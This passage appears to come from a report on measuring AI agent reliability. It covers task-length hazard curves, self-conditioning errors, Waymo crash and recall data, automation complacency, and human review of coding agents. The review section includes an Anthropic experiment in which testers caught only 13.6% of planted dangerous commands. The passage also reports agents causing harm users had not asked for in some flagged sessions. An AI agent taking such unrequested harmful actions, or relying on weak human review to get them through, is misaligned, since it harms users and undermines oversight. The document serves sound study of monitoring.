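A curve that shows success falling with task length can also mislead readers about what happens during a task. For example, an agent might face equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour on the easy ones and a constant 60% chance on the hard ones.

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent risk in the latest hour |
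|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 3% | 34% | 14% |

The agent does not become less likely to fail as it works through a task, even though its risk, when calculated from overall success rates, falls from 35% to 14% an hour. Almost all of the 4-hour tasks it completes are easy ones, so at that length the overall figures mostly reflect the low risk of easy tasks. Demographers have long known this effect from death rates, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote in 2025.

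Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't rule out a hazard that rises within every task. However well a log-logistic or Weibull curve is measured, a wide enough spread of difficulty can hide the rise. The shape Hamilton found is only a lower limit on the shape within a task.

Running the same task twice helps. Suppose three agents each complete 48.5% of 2-hour tasks, and their overall success falls with length exactly as in the table, but for different reasons:

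| What happens within a task | One run succeeds | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks equally hard, hazard falls | 48.5% | 24% |
| Easy and hard tasks as above, hazard constant | 48.5% | 34% |
| Difficulty varies even more, hazard rises steadily | 48.5% | 41% |

If the tasks are equally hard, success on one run doesn't change the chance of success on the next, and the agent succeeds twice about 23.5% of the time (0.485 × 0.485). If difficulty varies, a task that the agent completes once is more likely to be an easy one, so a second success becomes more likely.

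The middle row shows how to use this. Its 34% is also the success rate for a single run of a 4-hour task. With a constant hazard, two 2-hour runs offer as many chances to fail as one 4-hour run. Zhao's general formula is:

**chance that two runs of length t both succeed = S(2^(1/k) × t)**

Here k is the shape parameter within a task. A single task would have to be 2^(1/k) times as long to be as hard as succeeding twice at the original task. This factor is 2 if the hazard is constant, more than 2 if it falls during the task, and less than 2 if it rises.

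### What METR's repeated runs suggest

METR has published results for individual runs in two releases, one with 170 tasks and one with 228. Zhao applied the method to both and found no evidence of falling hazards. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 2 in any of the main analyses. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence against one.

The five most capable models in the older release show the opposite pattern, with stretch factors between about 1.2 and 1.35. GPT-5's was 1.23, with an interval of roughly 1.09 to 1.45, so its hazard appears to rise. The results from the newer release are less clear. Only five leading models had enough suitable runs for the same comparison, and three of them had intervals below 2. When Zhao used only tasks that people had timed and compared all pairs of runs, none of the ten leading models had an interval below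 2.

These results depend on several conditions that the data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task must be independent. A server fault that hits two runs at once makes them agree for the wrong reason. Zhao reduced this problem by comparing runs that METR had started at different times.
- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short tasks as for long ones.
- METR must not have chosen which tasks to repeat, or which runs to discard, in a way that depends on the results.
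- Overall success must follow a log-logistic curve.
- A 4-hour task must behave like a 2-hour task that goes on for another 2 hours.

The last condition is the hardest to accept because METR never tests the same task at two lengths. If that condition is false, the result may mean only that tasks get harder for an AI faster than they get longer for a person. Zhao says the data fit both readings. The paper is also a new preprint by a single author, who reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and reports checking the proofs and results personally. The warning about single curves is fairly secure because it rests on classical results, but other researchers still need to replicate the finding of rising hazards.

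Other evidence supports the idea that tasks differ a lot. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, which makes it mostly a steady agent in the terms of the repeated-run experiments. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing certain kinds of code. Their success rate also fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on 46% of 2-to-4-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts 21% (46% squared) for tasks twice as long, but the observed rate was 35%.

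The precautions the shop should take depend on which explanation is correct. If the agent's hazard really falls during a task, a supervisor should concentrate on the first hour, and if it rises, on the last. If tasks simply differ, supervising by elapsed time is the wrong approach, and the shop should find out which kinds of work the agent can do and delegate only those. The third explanation has the most direct support, and it is the easiest to test, because the shop can run its own tasks several times.

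### Counting errors step by step

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by scoring every step of a task instead of only the final result. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with an artificial task. They gave a model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. It had all the knowledge it needed and a complete plan, so any failure was in carrying out the plan.

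If a model gets each step right with a fixed probability and never repairs a mistake, a small improvement in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task it can complete. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error. At 99.9%, the figure is about 693. A test of single steps would show little difference between these two levels of accuracy. Likewise, a drop in accuracy too small to notice in a short test can make a model fail a long task.

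However, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and the length of the text the model had to read explained only part of the fall. Models were also more likely to make a mistake when the record of earlier turns contained their own mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. One plausible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

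Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, but reasoning models were not. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed relatively stable for Qwen3 in reasoning mode. Reasoning models could also carry out many more steps in one turn. In the paper's first version, as Kellogg (2025) quotes it, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even two steps without written reasoning, while the reasoning model R1 managed 200. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000.

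This is the clearest evidence that one error can cause another, because the experimenters knew the right answer at every step. It doesn't show that reasoning models are safe on long jobs, because adding numbers from a list involves no tools or ambiguous instructions. In Kraishan's study, reasoning models also noticed faulty tool results less often than similar models that don't reason at length.

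Self-conditioning also can't explain much of the curves above by itself. If one wrong step is enough to fail a task, the task has already failed before the first error can cause a second. Self-conditioning matters when an agent does many separate jobs in one session. An agent that works through 100 refunds in a single conversation might make one mistake and then repeat it. At least for models that don't reason before they answer, an easy precaution is to start a new conversation for each customer, so that the agent doesn't see its earlier mistakes.

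### When agents repair their mistakes

People make many mistakes on a long job and fix most of them, and agents increasingly do the same. Kwa and colleagues attribute agents' longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

In the simplest case, recovery stretches the curve without changing its shape. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps cause a lasting failure. Its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. The horizon would grow by the same amount if the agent made a tenth as many errors and repaired none, so we can't tell from the final results whether it repaired its errors or made fewer.

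Attempts at repair can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that models told to reconsider an answer sometimes replace a right one with a wrong one. If the agent in this example also spoiled 0.5% of its correct steps, its horizon would shrink from 693 steps to about 116, erasing most of the benefit of repair. A team that counts only successful repairs would not notice this loss.

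People may recover from errors better than agents do. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their hazard rate were constant, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but Ord observes that they completed more than 20%. Hamilton's fit gives people a shape parameter of 0.37, lower than any leading model's, and he suggests that this is because people correct errors better. But the human figures combine many people of different ability, which changes the shape of the curve in the same way as mixing easy and hard tasks, so the gap between people and agents could be partly or entirely an illusion.

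Outside checks can partly make up for an agent's limited ability to recover from errors. Li, Liu and colleagues give an example of a task with 100 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. Without checks, the agent has a 0.6% chance of getting every step right. With a check after every 13 steps that repairs faulty work 99% of the time, the risk that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. A single check at the end lowers the risk to about 1%, but only because their model assumes that 100 steps of faulty work can be repaired as reliably as 13. The model also assumes that nothing irreversible happens before the check. They therefore recommend checking before any serious irreversible action, wherever it falls in the task.

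The horizon also becomes misleading when actions are irreversible. METR scores a run by its outcome, so its curves reflect only the errors that agents fail to repair. A repaired error does no harm in a test environment, but in the shop's database job, the agent might email 3,000 customers the wrong balance halfway through and correct the records an hour later. A test that inspected only the finished database would count that run as a success.

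## Road records of driverless cars

Few companies publish both their AI agents' failures and how much the agents are used. But companies that test self-driving cars in California must report how many miles the cars drive and every *disengagement* (each time a car leaves autonomous mode on a public road).

### Disengagements per mile

Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019. The records show how much a conclusion can depend on the method, but they are too old to indicate how well these companies' cars drive now.

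| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo has the lowest rate per mile of the four companies, and Zoox's rate is seven times Waymo's. Waymo has the highest raw count and Pony AI the lowest, but Waymo drove about 2.7 million miles and Pony AI only about 190,000.

To find out whether the rates were falling, Pan and colleagues used their reliability growth model with miles as the exposure. In the model, doubling the miles driven in a month doubles the expected number of disengagements, so the slope, β, measures only the monthly change in the rate per mile. This method is called Poisson regression because it assumes that each month's count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events and has a variance equal to its mean.

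Real counts often vary more than that, a pattern called *overdispersion*. Suppose the refund agent handles the same number of requests every month and makes 1, 2, 1, 12, 2 and 6 double payments over six months, an average of 4 a month. If the mistakes were independent, a month with 12 or more double payments would happen about once in 90 years. More likely, one cause, such as a faulty update, produced most of the 12, so those 12 mistakes are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

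The usual measure of overdispersion is:

**φ = Σ [(observed − expected)² / expected] / (number of months − number of fitted parameters)**

φ should be about 1 for Poisson counts, but it is 4.7 for the shop's double payments. Statisticians correct for this overdispersion by multiplying the standard error of the slope by √φ.

Waymo's slope was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month. The uncorrected standard error was 0.011, but Waymo's φ was 2.03, so the corrected standard error was 0.011 × √2.03, or 0.016. The slope was therefore 1.3 standard errors below zero. Without the correction, it would have been almost two standard errors below zero, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Over two years, the best estimate is a 40% fall in the rate, with a 95% interval from a 72% fall to a 28% rise.

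| Company | Slope β | φ | Corrected standard error | Monthly change in rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI still show improvement after the correction. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. Zoox drove too few miles for its flat trend to mean much.

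The correction widens the intervals but doesn't explain why the disengagements clustered. A company might have changed its routes or added new cars, for example. Monthly totals also hide differences between individual cars. Min, Hong and colleagues modelled the cars separately in 2022 and reported reliability growth for some manufacturers.

Even a clear fall in disengagements wouldn't show that the cars had become safer. A test driver who doesn't notice the car drifting towards a cyclist won't disengage the system, while a nervous driver may take over at every junction when there is no danger. A company could lower its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. Pan and colleagues warn against adding disengagements and crashes together without a model of how severe each event is.

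### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths matter more than disengagements, but they are much rarer. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the answer:

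3 / (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ **275 million miles without a death**

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. If one person died during that driving, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes much more driving. Over 5 billion miles, there would be about 55 deaths with human drivers and about 44 with a car 20% safer. That difference is barely large enough to rule out chance with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale. When they wrote, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

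Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the distance in the calculation. But the calculation assumes a single, unchanging system, and Waymo has changed its software many times, so its mileage doesn't settle the matter. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

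### What the US crash-reporting order counts

Injuries are common enough to compare much sooner. The main source of data is an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, first issued in 2021. It requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or within 30 seconds of its use. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the rules from 16 June 2025:

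| | Earlier rules | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe crashes | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Minor crashes of driverless cars | Any property damage | Damage above $1,000, with exceptions |
| Crashes that involve several reporting companies | Each company reports | Usually one company reports |
| Months with no crashes to report | Report anyway | No report |

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describe the earlier rules. The most severe crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

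A company must still report a crash below the $1,000 damage threshold if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. It no longer has to report a crash in which another driver bumps its stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage. The number of reports could therefore fall after June 2025 without any improvement in driving, and the share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi struck something could rise.

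The order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive, so NHTSA warns that its counts are not rates. Researchers have to get the mileage elsewhere, and it may not match the incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents from several places by miles driven only in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. The authors point out this mismatch and add that their incidents include near misses. The number of incidents rose slightly over time while the rate fell slightly, but neither trend was statistically significant.

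### The newest comparisons with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage and combines it with the crash reports it submits to NHTSA. The figures below cover all 271.3 million miles, driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They include every crash of the stated kind, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
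|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals come from a simple calculation with Waymo's crash counts, which allows for chance but not for errors in the human rate. The last interval is the widest because Waymo had only 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

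The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48%. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so its figures don't show how often another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car.

Earlier results were similar. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Claims data avoid some of the problems with police reports,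 but Waymo took part in this study too. Outsiders can check Waymo's newest crash figures because the company publishes the underlying data.

### Disputes over the human baseline

Waymo's crash rate is easier to measure than the human rate it is compared with. Waymo estimates the human rate from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The comparison is therefore less precise than Quartz (2026) suggests when it says the human drivers were on identical routes.

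The human crash rate used as a baseline has a large effect on the results. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than the human rate there, but it would be only 66% lower if people in San Francisco crashed as rarely as people in Phoenix.

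People also don't report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The true share may differ from city to city, but without this correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those outcomes.

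Others may overcorrect by comparing all of Waymo's crash reports with police data, even though in 41% of those crashes the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Another common mistake is to compare a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Since Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, the fair comparison is with the human rate of crashed vehicles.

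The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car. Waymo replies that the average reflects what happens on the roads now, and that nobody has good mileage figures for sober drivers alone. Swiss Re could separate out newer cars, and compared with those, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

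None of these objections seems large enough to erase the difference in injury crashes. A group of human drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo's overall rate. But the result applies only to the conditions the cars drove in, mapped city streets with almost no snow.

### A software update that affected every car

A crash rate can miss failures that don't cause crashes. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses while children might have been getting on or off. Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

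The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and start moving again. All 3,067 cars that could drive without a person had the fault.

Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, soon after installing the release widely. Its engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Police or other authorities had issued 12 citations by then, but no collisions had occurred. Waymo decided to file a formal recall in December.

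The problem continued after the update. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. This was the same failure with a different cause, so fixing the first cause couldn't prevent it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which shows that human drivers make this error too.

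The useful rate for this failure is illegal passes per stopped school bus encountered, not per mile, because a car can pass a stopped bus only when it meets one. If Waymo drove more at night, when school buses are rare, its rate per mile would fall even if the software were no better.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo explained in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation before proceeding. A few such requests a day would be easy to handle, but many cars probably needed help at the same time when thousands of lights went dark. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in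 emergencies* (2025).

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures, including some that Waymo had disclosed to the state. In this filing, the city's transport agency asks the state for stricter rules. Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases, the car eventually continued without anyone having to fetch it. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's emergency line, mostly on hold.

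The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stoppages rather than cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with the 4% of stoppages that didn't resolve on their own. Waymo has asked the state to keep more detailed records confidential, so the city can't see them.

Waymo says that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Even if most cars coped most of the time, the rest failed in the same city during the same emergency. Emergency workers could have dealt with the 63 stranded cars much more easily if the failures had been spread over a year.

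Both cases are common-cause failures, and they show a weakness in the intervals for Waymo's crash rate, which assume that crashes happen independently. Every car can receive the same faulty update, so the next release could raise the whole fleet's crash rate, however many safe miles earlier versions have driven. Waymo's later recalls also cover the whole driverless fleet. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that might drive at speed into construction zones on freeways, a type of road that Waymo's crash comparison leaves out.

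### What carries over to software agents

A company can keep the same kind of record for its agents by logging exposure and software versions, as Pan and colleagues recommend. The measure of exposure should fit the type of failure, as with the school buses. The refund shop should calculate its rate of double payments per payment rather than per message, because answering more questions about delivery times doesn't give an agent more chances to pay twice.

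Waymo could trace the school-bus failure to one release because it knew which software each car was running and when. When the shop compares its agent's failure rates before and after an update, it should correct for overdispersion so that one bad week isn't mistaken for a trend. It could also install each update on a few copies of the agent first, which would limit the damage from a faulty update. The shop should also plan for an outage of its payment tool, when all the copies may ask the same few clerks for help at once.

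Other features of the road records are harder to copy for AI agents. Driving is a narrow task, yet the human crash rate differs more than threefold between cities. A general-purpose agent might read a file with one tool call and delete a database with the next, so its failures per 1,000 tool calls could double just because people gave it different work. Crashes are also easy to detect because they leave damage and often injuries, while a false statement in an email can go unnoticed for months.

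Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can count every mile and update every car. A company that sells an AI model usually can't do the same for agents its customers build, because the customers choose the tools and keep many of the records. The company and its customers would have to share data to measure how much those agents are used.

The largest gap is the lack of a human baseline. Police forces and state agencies have recorded crashes and mileage for decades, but nobody keeps a comparable public record of how often clerks refund the wrong customer. The shop can create its own baseline by auditing a random sample of its clerks' decisions before it hands the work to the agent. It should also keep sending some randomly chosen requests to clerks afterwards, so that if the agent's failure rate rises, it can tell whether the agent has got worse or the requests have got harder.

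## What human supervisors catch as agents do more

Waymo took the driver out of its cars, but most companies that use AI agents still rely on a person to stop some of the mistakes. At the refund shop, the clerk is this safety barrier, and the catch probability is the chance that the clerk stops a mistake. The shop can't calculate it from ordinary records, because nobody records the bad refunds the clerk misses. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers plant the failures.

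### Why watching a machine is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happened to the operators of industrial plants when computers took over the controls. Designers automated whatever they could and left people with the rest, which usually meant watching for faults and taking over when one occurred. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that automation made both jobs harder:

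- **Attention.** Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- **Skill.** Operators who no longer run the plant get worse at running it, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is at its hardest.
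- **Context.** Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no such picture.
- **Understanding.** If a company uses a computer because it decides better than a person, the person can't check each decision as it happens. He or she can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

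All four apply to the shop. A clerk who has spent a year approving the agent's refunds without handling any herself will be slower to notice a wrong one, and a clerk hired after the shop began using the agent may never have learned how to spot one.

Later experiments tested how well people monitor automated systems. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while watching for engine faults. The volunteers caught more than 70% of the faults when they did all three jobs by hand. When an imperfect automatic system took over watching the engines, they caught far fewer of the faults it missed. The drop disappeared when monitoring the automatic system was their only job.

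Psychologists call this drop in monitoring *complacency*. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They also reviewed *automation bias*, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, a clerk might approve a wrong refund because the agent's explanation sounds right.

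One remedy is to hand the work back to people from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists this among the well-established ways to prevent complacency, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. At the shop, clerks would decide some refunds themselves, which would also maintain the human baseline the shop needs for comparison.

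### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the timing.

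The car had driven itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles per hour. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Supervisors therefore can't be relied on to stay attentive for Bainbridge's half hour, since this operator had looked away repeatedly during a much shorter drive.

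Uber had also removed other safeguards. Engineers had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Uber's software could not brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash, because the design left that to the operator. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Uber had therefore made one person's attention more important without doing enough to maintain it. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency.

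A software agent can usually be paused without danger, unlike a car at 45 miles per hour, so its supervisor may have much longer to react. But an agent can take dozens of actions in the time its supervisor needs to read about one of them.

### How people supervise coding agents

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions and interrupt more. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still supervising the agent. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells Claude Code, though it also published several reasons to doubt it.

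Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than a dangerous mistake. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had enough to continue alone.

These figures support the argument in *The ironies of human factors* (2025) that engineers treat human variability as a liability when it is also an indispensable asset. A supervisor who tells the agent about a forgotten requirement does something no filter for bad actions could do, and measuring only the catch probability undervalues that supervisor.

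Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Stopping helps when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but Rabanser and colleagues found that agents do this poorly.

Anthropic's figure for human involvement, 73% of tool calls, is an upper bound. When the company checked Claude's classifications by hand, it found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. If the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. But they probably cluster in agents that send emails or move money, so most coding sessions would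 contain none and a customer-service agent might take one in every conversation.

People can spend a long time supervising agents this way. In a later report on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic put the average user's time with Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of what people catch when they approve an agent's actions. Users approved 97% of the permission requests Claude Code showed them. Most requests were probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93%.

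To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its *auto mode*, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems.

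| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automated check allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session caught about 17%, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well early and late in a session.

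Putting a person behind the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check also stopped but only 5% of those it missed, which are the ones that most need a second barrier.

The testers might have read more carefully if their own projects had been at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, and its article doesn't include how often the check blocks safe commands, even though a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

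Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't failure rates for ordinary use.

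Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but notes that the automated check still misses 11% of dangerous commands. In the experiment, people missed about eight times as large a share as the check did. This suggests that an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands for as many to get through as when people review them. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase.

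### A company that doubled its output

Programmers normally submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposal that a colleague can review before someone merges it into the main program. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using the company's records on 802 developers. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

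| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer grew 2.09-fold and total output grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

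The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the percentages and the 3.1-fold growth start from the same period, the number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about 70%, while the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

Some of this may be specific to a company that encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in the code repositories of 224 organisations, where people wrote fewer review comments per thousand lines. Pull requests written with AI were typically 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. That gap vanished when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that it depended more on who submitted the work than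 on whether they used AI.

Not every study finds that people pay less attention to AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones got about 9% more human comments. Reviewers seem to have cut back on reviewing all changes, rather than neglecting AI-written ones in particular.

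### What a flat revert rate can hide

Programmers can *revert* a merged change that causes trouble by undoing it with another change. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while output tripled. Developers also didn't open more bug fixes than new features in the weeks after an AI-written change.

This is evidence against a collapse in quality. If the new code had often crashed the product, people would have noticed and undone it. He and colleagues claim no more than that, because their data don't cover defects, outages or how hard the code has become to maintain.

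A revert requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a change and decide that undoing the change is the best repair. If people look less closely, fewer faults lead to a revert. Here is an invented example in which the two effects cancel out:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Faulty changes | 40 (4%) | 248 (8%) |
| Faulty changes that someone notices and reverts | 20 (half) | 62 (a quarter) |
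| **Revert rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| **Faulty changes still in the program** | **20** | **186** |

The same flat rate would appear if automated reviewers had replaced people without any loss. The company could tell these cases apart by having experts count the faults in a random sample of merged changes. The experts would need to be equally careful before and after, since closer inspection finds more faults.

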